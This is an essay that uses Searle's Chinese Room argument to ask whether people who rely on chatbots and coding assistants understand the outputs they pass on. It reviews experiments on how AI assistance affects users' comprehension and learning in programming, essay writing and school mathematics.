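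Whether a chatbot understands what it explains could matter to the user, because it may be unable to pass on understanding that it lacks. Boyd assumes, for the sake of argument, that the speaker understands what she is explaining, but Malfatti argues that the speaker does not always need to. Malfatti imagines Lilith, a science teacher who privately denies that human activity is warming the planet. Lilith reads the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, understands the theory in them and teaches it well. On Malfatti's view, such a speaker can give her students an understanding of climate change that she lacks herself, provided that she understands the theory.

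Searle would say that a chatbot does not understand the theory either. But Malfatti's condition applies to speakers who produce understanding intentionally, and an explanation may also help a reader when nobody intended it to. Lackey holds that when we gain knowledge from testimony, we learn from the speaker's words, not her state of mind. Boyd sees no reason why we could not gain understanding from words too. If so, a correct explanation from a chatbot can enable the manager to answer Hills's questions, whether or not the chatbot understands anything.

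It is more important that the explanation be correct, and chatbots sometimes give wrong ones. Suppose this chatbot is often wrong about queries but happens to be right about hers. Philosophers usually deny that a person knows something if she could easily have been wrong about it. Their standard example is someone who sees a barn and believes it is one, unaware that it is the only real barn in an area full of fake fronts. But according to Boyd, several philosophers, including Grimm and Pritchard, think a person can understand something despite this kind of luck. They would then have to accept that the manager might understand why her query is correct without knowing that it is correct. Philosophers who regard understanding as a kind of knowledge will disagree. In practice, she can find out whether the query is correct by comparing the list with her folder.

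### Degrees of understanding

Searle ranked the languages he knew by how well he understood them, from English, which he clearly understood, down to Chinese, which he clearly did not. He also accepted his critics' point that in many other cases, whether someone understands is not simply a matter of fact but a matter for decision.

A user of an AI tool may be anywhere on this scale. A manager who cannot read any of the query is as clear a case of not understanding as Searle with his Chinese symbols, even though borderline cases exist. If she can read some of it, there may be no good yes-or-no answer to whether she understands the query, but there is still a definite answer to whether she knows what the last line does.

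Searle's scale also measures only how well he knows what sentences mean. Suppose the chatbot had added a note in English: "This lists invoices issued in September with no payment date." The manager would understand every word but still not know whether an empty payment date in her firm's database means that the customer has not paid. A user can therefore fully understand what an output means without understanding at all why it is correct. This must be common now that chatbots answer most people in their own language.

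The manager may understand why some parts of the query are correct but not others. If she understands the dates but not the last line, she can safely adapt the query for October, but she won't foresee the problem that will arise when the firm starts accepting instalments.

Her understanding may also be shallow. Wei gives the example of a child who says that the Earth goes around the Sun because the Sun's gravity keeps it there. This counts as understanding in a classroom, but it might not in a university seminar on astrophysics, where the standard is higher. Wei's logic therefore has numbered levels, with minimal understanding at 1, everyday understanding at 2, and a scientist's typical understanding at some higher number. Ideal understanding means meeting the standard at every level. Anyone who meets a higher standard for a fact also meets the lower ones. Comparisons between people are also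 made one fact at a time. The administrator may understand better than the manager why the query works, while she understands better than he does why a particular customer never pays on time.

The manager does well by office standards if she can say that the dates limit the list to September. A teacher of database programming might ask why the query looks for invoices issued before 1 October instead of up to 30 September. Some databases store a time with each date, and in those "up to 30 September" would stop at the start of that day and miss invoices issued during it.

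Wei also gives less weight to explanations that only list possible causes. Someone who knows only that lightning, arson, a campfire or a faulty power line started a forest fire has an explanation of a sort, but not the specific cause. Chatbots often answer this way. If the manager's list came back empty one month, the chatbot might suggest that everyone had paid, that she had entered the wrong year or that the name of a field had changed. She would understand more if she could tell which it was. Kareem Khalifa, another of the philosophers Boyd quotes, takes grasping to be this ability to judge reliably between possible explanations.

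The logic does not determine which standard to apply in a given case, and Wei does not claim that it does. It seems reasonable to base the choice on what will happen if the output is wrong. A manager who is about to make some polite phone calls needs less understanding than one who is about to sue 27 customers.

### The query and the model that wrote it

The manager can fully understand why the query is correct without knowing why the chatbot wrote it. The query is correct because of what the dates do and how the staff record payments, and it would be correct for the same reasons if the administrator had typed it or the manager had copied it from a manual. The chatbot wrote it because of its training, its weights and the words of her request. If a different model had produced the same five lines, the explanation of how it did so would probably be different.

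A full account of the computation would not explain the query either, just as it would not have taught the woman with the supplier any Chinese. A researcher might learn that the model wrote the last line because similar lines were common in its training text, and still not know whether the staff of one small office fill in paid_on. The researcher's account could also be complete and accurate even if the query were wrong.

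This separation is compatible with Malfatti's principle that we must understand a theory before we can understand something by means of it, though the two might seem to conflict. The manager uses the query to understand why those 27 unpaid invoices are on the list, so she has to be able to read the query. She does not need to understand the model that wrote it, just as a student does not need to understand the printing press to learn from a textbook.

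The objection is stronger when the tool's output is nothing like a query. Suppose the manager uses a model trained on old payment records to predict which customers will pay late this month, and it gives her only a list of names. The list contains no reasoning that she could follow, put in her own words or apply to another customer. If a customer does pay late, she could telephone to find out the reason, such as a lost contract. But to learn what in the old records led the model to pick that name, she would need an explanation of the computation.

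## Is the user of an AI tool like the man in Searle's room?

If the manager passes her list of likely late payers to a colleague, she does roughly what the man in Searle's room does when he hands out his Chinese answers. The list may well be right, but she could not defend it. Since chatbots became common, several writers have gone further and suggested that people who use AI tools are becoming like that man.

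Writers have compared the user of an AI tool to the man in Searle's room in essays, blog posts and opinion pieces, not in research. None of them tested the comparison on users, so their reasoning is the only support for it.

### Who draws the comparison

An article by two business-school academics, which Stuff (2024) republished, suggests that teachers worry less about whether ChatGPT understands than about whether the students who use it do. The students may have become "mere inputs in a system they're no longer equipped to understand". Clay Shirky, who helps teachers at New York University adapt to digital tools, fears in *Is AI Enhancing Education or Replacing It?* (2025) that universities are letting students "build custom Chinese Rooms for themselves, one assignment at a time".

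*Other Chinese Rooms* describes a "reverse Chinese room", in which an AI system decides what to do and a person does it without understanding why. For example, a doctor adopts the treatment that a diagnostic program recommends, or an employee sends a customer a reply that a chatbot wrote. According to the essay, the man and the rule book have swapped roles, but Searle's man already followed the book's instructions, so this reverses very little. The main change is that the person does less work, since the doctor receives a complete answer, whereas Searle's man has to work out each one from the rules.

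In *Do Not Be the Courier*, Costa applies the comparison to programming. Someone pastes an error message into a chatbot, pastes the chatbot's fix into the program, and repeats this until the errors stop. Costa warns programmers that they can become couriers, carrying code they cannot read.

The education writer Punya Mishra published the essay *We Are All Living in Searle's Chinese Room* in October 2025, shortly after Searle's death. Mishra puts users mostly outside the room. He thinks chatbots manipulate symbols without understanding them, and the people who read the symbols supply the meaning. But he ends by placing us inside as well, as the room's operators, interpreters and "willing believers".

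*A Misanthropic Reinterpretation of the Chinese Room Problem* (2013) already applied Searle's example to people. It suggests that many people spend most of their waking lives running through preprogrammed reactions, without understanding or thinking at all.

The closest research counterpart to the man in Searle's room seems to be the "echoborg", which *A truly human interface* defines as a person whose words come wholly or partly from a computer program. In Corti and Gillespie's method, the person hears a chatbot's replies through an earpiece and repeats them aloud as they arrive. *The Body That Speaks* reports that echoborgs could pass as people speaking for themselves in ten-minute face-to-face conversations. Their conversation partners tended to think the echoborgs had a personality disorder or were acting, which the paper attributes to the chatbot. These results concern what the listeners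 noticed, not what the speakers understood, so they do not test whether the user of an AI tool is like the man in Searle's room.

### The argument in three steps

Stated as an argument, the comparison would go something like this:

1. The room operator gives correct answers in Chinese without understanding them.
2. The user of an opaque model is in the same position as the room operator.
3. Therefore the user does not understand the model's output.

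Even many of Searle's critics accept the first premise. The conclusion follows if "the same position" means alike in whatever respect explains why the man does not understand. Other similarities do not support the conclusion. For example, the man and the user both hand over text they did not compose, but so does a newsreader, who may understand the news very well.

Searle explains the failure by saying that the man does not know what the Chinese sentences mean and does not find out by following the rules. We can therefore test the second premise by asking whether each person can follow the rules that produce the output and whether they can read the output.

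| Person | Can they follow the rules? | Can they read the output? |
|---|---|---|
| Searle's man | Yes | No |
| An English reader with a chatbot's English answer | No | Yes |
| A non-programmer who ships generated code | No | No |
| A programmer reading her own code | Yes | Yes |
| The woman who sent her supplier a Chinese message | No | No |

None of the AI users in the table has the same pair of answers as Searle's man. An English reader with an English answer is his exact opposite, because she understands the output but not what happened inside the model. Suppose she asks why ice floats and learns that water expands when it freezes, so ice weighs less than the same volume of water. She can then work out that a substance that shrinks when it freezes would sink in its own liquid. The man could hand out the same explanation in Chinese but couldn't work out anything from it.

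A user can read an output without understanding why it is correct, as the list of late payers shows, and without having checked it. *Other Chinese Rooms* mentions lawyers whom courts punished for filing briefs that cited non-existent cases. The lawyers could read their briefs but had not looked up the cases.

A non-programmer is closer to the man in Searle's room than a programmer is. *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding* (Thomas, 2026) describes "vibe coding" as creating large amounts of complex AI-generated code, often with the intention that no human will read it. Someone who ships code she cannot read knows neither what the symbols mean nor the rules for manipulating them, whereas the man at least knows the rules. However, she can run the program and see what it does, while the man never finds out whether his answers made sense to anyone.

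The user may not learn enough by running a program. Costa points out that switching to a larger number type can postpone a fault without fixing the mistaken assumption behind it. Suppose a program counts visitors using eight binary digits, which can represent only the numbers from 0 to 255, so the counter returns to 0 when the 256th visitor arrives. The user complains, the chatbot rewrites the program to use sixteen digits, and the counter works again until the 65,536th visitor. If she tests it with a few hundred visitors, it will seem fixed, but a programmer who read the new line would ask how many visitors to expect.

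Experienced programmers read generated code in this way. *Vibe coding* (2025) describes one who watched an AI tool build diagrams out of basic web code and suspected that a ready-made library already did the job. Others compared names in the new code with the rest of the project. Like the non-programmer, these programmers couldn't follow the model's computation, but they did better because they could read the code it wrote.

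Even the programmer with her own code should get only a qualified "yes" in both columns, because her program depends on other software that she has probably never read. Costa calls the ability to explain what code means in the context where it runs "semantic ownership", and says it can be partial as long as she knows which parts she has checked and which she is trusting.

### Knowing what you mean to say

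The woman who wrote to her supplier knows what she means to say, although she can neither follow the rules nor read the result and so looks worse off than Searle's man in the table. She knows that she is asking for 200 brackets, why she needs them and what a sensible reply would be, whereas the man does not even know that he is having a conversation.

Because she knows this, she can check the result in ways that the man cannot. If 200 brackets arrive, the translation was probably good enough. She could also ask another chatbot to translate the Chinese back into English and compare the result with what she typed. This would catch many errors, but not all. Suppose she writes on a Monday that she needs the brackets "next Friday", meaning the Friday four days away. A natural Chinese translation would mean the Friday of the following week, but translating it back into English would naturally give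 "next Friday" again. She would see no error, and the brackets would arrive a week late.

*William A. v. Clarksville-Montgomery County School System* (Kethledge, 2025), a US federal appeals court opinion, describes a student in Tennessee who was in a somewhat similar position. William A., who is dyslexic, finished high school with a grade average of 3.4 but could not read or even spell his own name. To write a paper, he dictated his topic to speech-to-text software and pasted the words into a tool like ChatGPT, which wrote the paper. He then pasted the paper into his document and ran it through a program that corrected the style.

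Shirky calls this a practical version of the Chinese room, and William did follow simple steps to produce text that he could not read. But copying and pasting did not determine the words in the paper the way the rules in Searle's book determine the Chinese answers. William also spoke English, and the school had let him use software that reads printed text aloud, so he could in principle have listened to a paper and understood it. Kethledge does not say whether he did. Searle's man would not understand the Chinese answers even if he heard them read aloud.

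### Does opacity explain the failure?

Searle's man can read every rule, but the second premise is about users of an opaque model, which suggests that opacity is what stops them from understanding. When critics argued that the whole room might understand Chinese, Searle replied that the man could memorise the rules, do all the calculations in his head and leave the room. The whole process would then take place inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese.

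One could object that the process is still opaque to the man in the room, because he sees each step without seeing how the steps fit together. *Searle's Inside Man*, an essay that rejects Searle's argument, compares his view of the room to watching a film one pixel at a time. This is fair if the book is enormous, but suppose it contains only one rule, which is to hand back the same row of symbols whatever comes in. The symbols are Chinese for "Please go on." The man now knows the entire program and can predict every output, but he still doesn't know what he is saying. A person can therefore fail to understand an output even when nothing about the process is opaque to her.

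The opposite is also possible. Suppose that a learned program fills in this small sudoku, in which every row, every column and every two-by-two block must contain each number from 1 to 4 once:

```
1 2 | 3 4
3 4 | 1 2
----+----
2 1 | 4 3
4 3 | 2 1
```

A reader can check in about a minute that each of the four rows, four columns and four blocks contains every number once, and that the program did not change any of the numbers printed in the puzzle. She then knows that the grid is a solution and understands why, since a solution is a grid that meets these conditions. This is true whether the numbers came from an opaque model or a lucky guess.

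The check does not show that this is the only solution. If the puzzle left blank the four squares where the top two rows cross the first and third columns, she could swap the 1s and 3s in those squares and get a second correct grid. She also may not know how to find a solution herself. But neither gap in her knowledge has anything to do with being unable to see inside the model.

Opacity matters more when the output has nothing equivalent to the rows and columns, as with the list of late payers. *Other Chinese Rooms* says that a doctor might not fully understand an AI system's recommendation because the system's logic is opaque or because she has come to rely on it too much. Thinking harder about her patient could help with her over-reliance, but not with the opacity.

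### Operator, questioner or courier

The man in Searle's room is the operator, who carries out the program. The people outside are questioners, who send in questions and read the answers. AI users can also be couriers, who pass an answer from its source to somebody else.

A chatbot's user is not like the man in Searle's room, because the company's computers carry out the program. She is like the people outside who send in the questions. Searle writes that any meaning a computer's symbols seem to have is in the minds of its programmers and users, "those who send in the input and those who interpret the output". This implies that users are among those who understand the output, provided that they can interpret it.

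Mishra's remarks about people outside the room fit this passage. He supports them with ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a therapist by simple pattern matching. Mishra concludes from it that people can't help reading understanding into such a conversation, even when they know better. But a person can supply the meaning only if she reads the language, and the woman with the supplier does not. Finding meaning in a fluent answer also doesn't show that the answer is true. Mishra's closing suggestion that we are also the room's operators works only as a metaphor, since the people he describes chat with language models and don't carry out the models' calculations.

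A questioner can also influence the answer. Costa gives the example of someone who describes their symptoms to a chatbot and mentions blood pressure. The chatbot may then explain the symptoms in terms of blood pressure, but if the same person mentions diet in a new conversation, it may explain them in terms of diet. The user may think the chatbot has confirmed their guess when it has only elaborated on it. Costa recommends asking for several possible causes and a test that would distinguish between them.

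The same person can have more than one role. The woman is a questioner when she types her request in English and a courier when she sends the Chinese text. Many couriers understand what they carry. An echoborg repeating a chatbot's English sentences presumably knows what most of them mean. *Other Chinese Rooms* also describes an "inverse Chinese room", such as a call-centre worker who understands a customer's problem, and may even see a solution, but has to read from a script. The concern in the essays is narrower. It is about what we can call relaying, or passing on an output without being able to judge or explain it. We can't tell whether a user is relaying just from knowing that she passed on a machine's text.

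### What a correct answer proves

Searle argued that following a program is not enough for understanding, but this doesn't imply that everyone who follows a program lacks understanding. The man in his room could take Chinese lessons in the evenings and keep using the rule book during the day. After a few years he would understand his own answers because of the lessons, not the book. Similarly, a user who gets a query from a chatbot can study it or ask a colleague about it, and may come to understand it very well. The argument about users therefore fails as a general claim, although its conclusion is true of some of them.

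Another part of Searle's story does apply to users. The people outside the room cannot tell from the man's answers that he understands only the English ones. Likewise, a correct output from an AI tool does not prove that the user who hands it over understands it.

William's school made this mistake. It defended itself by pointing out that he had kept an average above 3.0 and moved up a grade each year. Shirky says the school also argued that following instructions was an acceptable substitute for literacy, but Kethledge's opinion mentions no such argument. The court found that the help William received in mathematics had enabled him to learn the subject, whereas his workarounds for reading "simply did the work for him". It upheld an order for 888 hours of tutoring. The blog Conversable Economist (2025) replies to Shirky that William had learned some useful skills, because dictating a topic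 and handling several programs is not trivial. On this view, the school's real failure was to misrepresent what he had learned. That seems right, and compatible with Shirky's main complaint about using finished work to measure learning.

Students could always copy, so good work was never perfect evidence of understanding. AI tools might weaken that evidence further. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose half of a class understands a topic and, without AI, 90% of that half and 20% of the other half hand in a good essay. A teacher who reads a good essay can then be about 82% confident that the student understands the topic, because 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.10) is about 0.82. If AI raises the two rates to 95% and 90%, her confidence should fall to about 51%, barely above the 50% she had before reading the essay.

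*Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), a study of students using the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, draws the same conclusion about code. If students can produce more correct code without a matching gain in understanding, correct code becomes an unreliable sign of learning, because the student may be unable to explain the program, anticipate its side effects or maintain it when the requirements change.

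Asking the person for an explanation is better, provided that she answers without the chatbot, as with Hills's six questions. *Searle's Inside Man* imagines a room with one slot for English and another for Chinese. If someone asks through the English slot whether the man knows what they have been discussing, he has to say no, but if they ask in Chinese, the rule book produces the reply "Of course I know." The essay argues that the man can't judge what the room understands, but whether or not that is right, his English answer is the one that shows what he himself understands.

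Programmers apply a similar standard to themselves. *Faulty Towers, vibe sickness, and the vibe bobsled* quotes a rule from Simon Willison, a programmer who writes in favour of AI tools. He will not add code to a project unless he could explain to somebody else exactly what it does. He does not regard AI-written code as vibe coding if a person has reviewed it, tested it and made sure they can explain it. Costa's test is to leave the chat and explain in plain words what was wrong, why the change should fix it and what might still be wrong. Searle's man could not give any of these explanations for his Chinese replies, even though he has read every rule.

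### Users who stop reading

Defenders of the analogy can accept all these differences and reply that they matter little in practice. A user can read an English answer, check a sudoku or ask what a line of code does, but these abilities help only if she uses them. A man who reads Chinese fluently but copies out his answers without looking at what they mean would know no more about any particular answer than Searle's man does. A user who habitually sends text unread, or accepts code as soon as the errors stop, puts herself in the same position.

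This is the best case for the analogy because it does not depend on how the model works or on whether the user is the operator. Some evidence suggests the problem is real. *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026) cites findings that programmers struggle to understand their own code when working with AI agents. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, participants who actively checked the code understood it significantly better than those who passively accepted it. Employers may also encourage passive acceptance. Thomas describes managers who set quotas for how much of their employees' code AI must generate.

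It is much harder to say how common such users are. Johnston (2025), in *The Johnston test for human intelligence*, predicts that AI will soon set, complete and mark university assignments, like Chinese rooms talking to one another. He cites a British survey in which about 90% of students reported using AI for their assessments. Most claimed they used it only to help them understand concepts. Johnston does not believe them, but gives no evidence that they were lying.

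Even a user who has stopped reading the output differs from Searle's man, because she can start again, whereas he could stare at his symbols for a year without learning what they mean. But an ability that she doesn't use may weaken. *Other Chinese Rooms* warns that a doctor who always defers to an algorithm could lose some of her clinical judgment.

Students may never acquire the ability. Shirky quotes a final-year student who wrote on Reddit that they could not go ten seconds without ChatGPT while doing assignments and expected to graduate having retained nothing from the degree. An experienced programmer who has become careless can read the next piece of code more closely, but this student would first have to learn the subject.

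## Experiments on what users understand of AI-made work

To test what people lose when an AI tool does part of their work, researchers usually let one group use the tool, give another group a more limited tool or none, and then question both groups without the tool. The results depend a good deal on the questions. Someone who can't remember the code she submitted may still be able to explain it when she sees it again, but that doesn't mean she has learned much that would help her with the next program.

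### Learning a new code library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to work with Trio, a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) for running several things at once. All wrote Python at least once a week, and none had used Trio. They had 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run. Everyone could read the instructions and search the web. A random half also had a chat assistant, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could see their code and would write complete solutions on request. Everyone then took a quiz about Trio without using AI.

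The people with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average, out of 27. That is about 15% of the marks, although the paper gives 17%, or 0.74 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 77% of the people who worked without AI would have scored higher than the average person who had it. The assistant didn't clearly save time, since the difference in average time was small enough to be due to chance. However, everyone who had it finished both tasks, while 4 of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second.

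The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people without the assistant learned more because they made more mistakes and had to fix them. They made a median of three errors, compared with one for people with the assistant. Fixing some of these errors teaches a programmer how Trio starts tasks. For example, Trio reports an error if she calls a function herself and passes it the result, instead of passing the function for Trio to start later. Shen and Tamkin's explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not vary the number of errors separately from the use of AI.

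Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings of the people with the assistant and grouped most of them by how they used it:

| Manner of use | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the assistant write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over the rest | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Kept asking the assistant to fix or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
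| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had the assistant write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

Weighted by group size, these scores average about 51%, so the people without AI must have averaged roughly 66%. The seven people who asked only about concepts therefore did about as well as those without AI. The two who generated code and then asked about it did better still, but two people are too few to support much of a conclusion. Participants also chose their own way of working, so those who asked good questions may have been more motivated or more able to begin with.

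Still, the contrast between those two people and the four who had the assistant write everything is suggestive. Both groups got their code from the same model and couldn't see how it had produced the code, but only the two asked for explanations of the subject. Typing out the generated code instead of pasting it made no notable difference to people's scores, which suggests that thinking about the code matters more than typing it.

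The trial lasted about an hour, and the participants earned a flat fee for working as fast as they could, so they had less reason to learn Trio than someone who needed it for a job. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, says the trial examined whether AI made people less likely to understand the code they had just written. The quiz tested this only indirectly, because everyone answered the same questions about Trio rather than questions about their own programs.

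### Understanding one's own program

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked people about their own code. They had 54 computer science students build a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses with a five-by-five board. Half used a coding agent, which edits the user's files directly. The other half used a chatbot that could not see their code and offered only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write the program or adapt the snippets themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1.

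The students with the agent produced better pages in less time. They then scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on twelve questions about their code. Six asked them to recognise what was in the code. The other six showed them a snippet and asked what it was for or what would happen if it changed.

The gap appeared in every type of question except those that asked students to predict the effect of a change. Predicting such effects is a better sign of understanding why something works than remembering the names of its parts. However, each student answered at most three of these questions, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. Its clearest finding is that the students with the agent remembered less of their code and knew less about what its parts were for.

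Next, everyone had to add features to their page, such as a reset button, with only the chatbot to help. The students who had used the agent did slightly better, apparently because they started from better code. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the first version, these students did worse than the others. That adjustment is open to question, since the agent was the reason many of the first versions were better. A student who only wants a working page that she can extend would care more about the unadjusted result, in which the agent did no harm.

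Pages built with the agent also didn't reflect differences in students' programming skill. Among chatbot users, students who had done well on an earlier test of web programming built better pages. Among agent users, weaker programmers built pages as good as those of stronger programmers but understood their own pages less well.

Balepur and colleagues had no group that worked without AI, partly because people in such groups often use it anyway. In two pilot studies by Shen and Tamkin, 35% and then about 25% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it. They switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

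In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) compared generated code with code that people wrote alone. Their 35 participants ranged from students to professional developers. Each wrote one short piece of Java unaided and produced another with a chatbot running on Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model. For a third task, they read only the description at first, and the researchers supplied the code later. The researchers then planted errors in all three programs, for instance by reversing a condition or adding one to a number, and asked the participants to find them. Until then, the participants did not know that the study was about understanding.

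| Code | Planted errors found | Average time spent looking | Estimated time per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 32.5 s |
| Produced with the chatbot | 80% | 2 min 33 s | 41.6 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 87.2 s |

The estimates in the last column adjust for differences in experience and other factors. The total times are not exactly comparable, because the unseen program contained five errors and the others four, but participants clearly understood code they had produced with the chatbot better than code they had never seen. The difference in understanding between chatbot-generated code and their own was smaller and barely statistically significant.

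Memory accounts for much of that smaller difference. Participants said they found 59.3% of the errors they spotted in their own code by remembering the original, against 34.3% in the generated code. By rough arithmetic, they spotted about 52% of all the planted errors in their own code from memory, and about 27% of those in the generated code. They found about another 36% in their own code and 53% in the generated code some other way, presumably by working them out. So they could reason about generated code well enough, but they remembered less of it.

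Many people would accept that loss for programs this short. The chatbot cut the average programming time from almost 25 minutes to under 15, while participants spent only 30 seconds longer looking for errors and found slightly fewer of them. Three participants said they saw little or no difference in such small tasks but expected one in larger programs, which the experiment did not test.

In both studies, people who put in less effort understood less. Oertel and colleagues found significantly weaker comprehension among participants who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task. In the study by Balepur and colleagues, students who approved the agent's changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions, while those who accepted them automatically averaged 62%. But one group had only seven students and the other six. The careful reviewers had also done better on the test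 of web programming, so careful review may partly reflect existing understanding as well as improve it.

Bergh (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, found a similar combination of better work and weaker memory. Students with ChatGPT scored 89% on their coding tasks, against 69% for students without it. On a cued recall test immediately afterwards, the students with ChatGPT scored 41%, against 53% for the others. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they forgot over the next 48 hours, so the students with ChatGPT seem to have taken in less at the time rather than forgotten it faster. The study tested memory, so it doesn't show whether the students could have explained the code with it in front of them.

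Some studies found no loss of understanding. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment by Qiao and colleagues in which 15 people got more done with GitHub Copilot but understood the existing code no better. They also cite Alakmeh and colleagues, who found no major difference in comprehension among 21 people, although those who let the AI direct the work did well only while they had access to it. In *ChatGPT in Introductory Programming* (2025), two groups of students each used ChatGPT for a different assignment. It made no significant difference to their quiz scores on programming concepts after the first assignment, and the group that used it for the second scored higher afterwards. But the quizzes were short, and on one of the five questions after the first assignment, 91.7% of one group and nobody in the other answered correctly. Access to ChatGPT alone is unlikely to explain so large a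 gap.

### Essays and mathematics

The best-known study of writing is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues. They divided 54 people into three equal groups, which wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools while scalp sensors recorded their brain activity. According to The Decoder's *MIT study shows cognitive debt through ChatGPT*, the participants were mostly college students and had 20 minutes for each essay. They wrote one essay in each of three sessions over four months.

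Minutes after they finished, people in the ChatGPT group were worse than the others at quoting from their own essays. They also felt less strongly that the essays were theirs. Their brain recordings showed the weakest connections between regions, which many people took as evidence that chatbots make their users think less. But Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reports Kosmyna's view that more connectivity is not necessarily good or bad, since it can indicate deeper engagement but also inefficient thinking or overload.

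Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that the study would have needed about 159 participants, roughly three times as many as it had, for a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. A smaller study can still detect a large effect, so the calculation does not refute the finding about quotations. But small studies that find an effect tend to overestimate its size, and Kosmyna and colleagues made a great many comparisons.

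In an even smaller fourth session, 18 of the participants swapped conditions. Those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it, and those who had worked without tools used it. Kosmyna and colleagues say that the people who switched to ChatGPT remembered more, which would suggest that ChatGPT does less harm to someone who has already thought about a topic. However, Stanković and colleagues point out that the paper's results and discussion sections report opposite findings about which group quoted more accurately. All the participants were also writing about a topic they had already covered, so practice may account for some of what they remembered.

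The more basic problem is that being able to quote a text is a poor measure of understanding it. A writer may forget her exact sentences and still be able to defend her argument, and an actor can recite a speech about physics without being able to explain it. Stanković and colleagues note that the interviewers asked participants about their arguments, which would have been a better test, but that the paper does not report the results.

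A much larger experiment in Turkey tested what students could do on their own. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly 1,000 high-school students practising mathematics. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes four 90-minute sessions in about fifty classrooms in the autumn of 2023. Some students had only their textbooks and notes. Others had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which used the same kind of chatbot. GPT Tutor drew on advice from teachers and gave hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*.

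Suppose a student has to solve 3*x* + 5 = 20. An ordinary chatbot would probably show her each step and finish with *x* = 5. A tutor that gives hints might ask what she could subtract from both sides, then leave her to get 3*x* = 15 and work out that she must divide by 3. She gets the right answer either way, but only the hint requires her to use the method she is supposed to be learning.

When the researchers took the tools away, students who had used GPT Base got grades 17% lower than those of students who had never had AI. GPT Tutor largely prevented this harm, but that does not show that it taught students more than a textbook would. The grades also measure whether students could solve problems, not whether they could explain the solutions, and the results come from a single school. Still, of all these studies, this one has by far the largest sample in a real setting, and its comparison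 of two chatbots shows that the effect depends on how the tool gives its help.

It is hard to tell how far these findings apply to newer models. GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B were all well behind the leading models by autumn 2026. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines the results of earlier studies, found no significant difference between versions of ChatGPT, but it discusses only versions 3.5 and 4. A better model might explain things more clearly. It might also make fewer mistakes, which would give its user less reason to look at the output and, if Shen and Tamkin are right about errors, fewer chances to learn.

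### Do users know what they don't understand?

A user who wrongly believes that she understands an output has no reason to ask questions about it or find someone who does understand it.

Psychologists had found such mistaken beliefs long before chatbots. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth. People tend to think they understand how everyday things such as zips work, but when they have to write a step-by-step explanation, they find gaps and rate their understanding lower. Someone who uses a zip every day can mistake her skill with it for knowledge of how the teeth lock together. In 2015, Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Keil reported that searching the web also inflates people's sense of what they know, as if they were counting what they could look up as things they knew.

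Chatbots might make this worse, because people usually check their understanding when something seems difficult, and a smooth, immediate answer seldom does. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes this as a recurring pattern in the research, especially among novices. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a paper on AI and self-assessment, cites "AI makes you smarter but none the wiser" by Fernandes and colleagues, which reports a disconnect between how well people perform and how well they judge their own performance.

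The programming experiments are more reassuring. In the study by Balepur and colleagues, students who used the coding agent reported a poorer understanding of their code than the chatbot users did, and they did understand it less well. Most still preferred the agent, and one explained, "I didn't have to think at all." In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the people without AI said they had learned more, and they scored higher on the quiz. Oertel and colleagues found that participants who rated their understanding of a program higher also found its errors faster, although 18 of the 33 people who gave ratings rated their understanding of their own code and the generated code the same.

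*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) asked 704 learners to predict their scores on a final test. On average, learners in every group scored higher than they had predicted. The average gap was 0.93 questions for those who had worked without AI and 0.53 for those who had used AI with no extra support. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The results give no sign that AI made learners overconfident about the test.

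These findings may conflict less than they seem to, because people can judge several different things about their own performance. A student who has just watched an agent write her program knows she didn't write it, so it isn't surprising that she rates her understanding lower. She knows much less about whether the program is right. If it contains an error she can't recognise, she may know how little she understands and still be too confident about the work she hands in. Knowing that she understands less is also easier than knowing how much less. To find out how much less, she would probably have to try to explain the program, as Rozenblit and Keil's participants did with everyday objects.

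Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, propose the word "Epistemia" for a condition in which plausible language takes the place of evaluation and produces "the feeling of knowing without the labor of judgment". A search engine returns several documents for the reader to compare, whereas a chatbot combines its material into one fluent answer. They warn that this answer may be wrong, and also that evaluating it becomes optional even when it is right.

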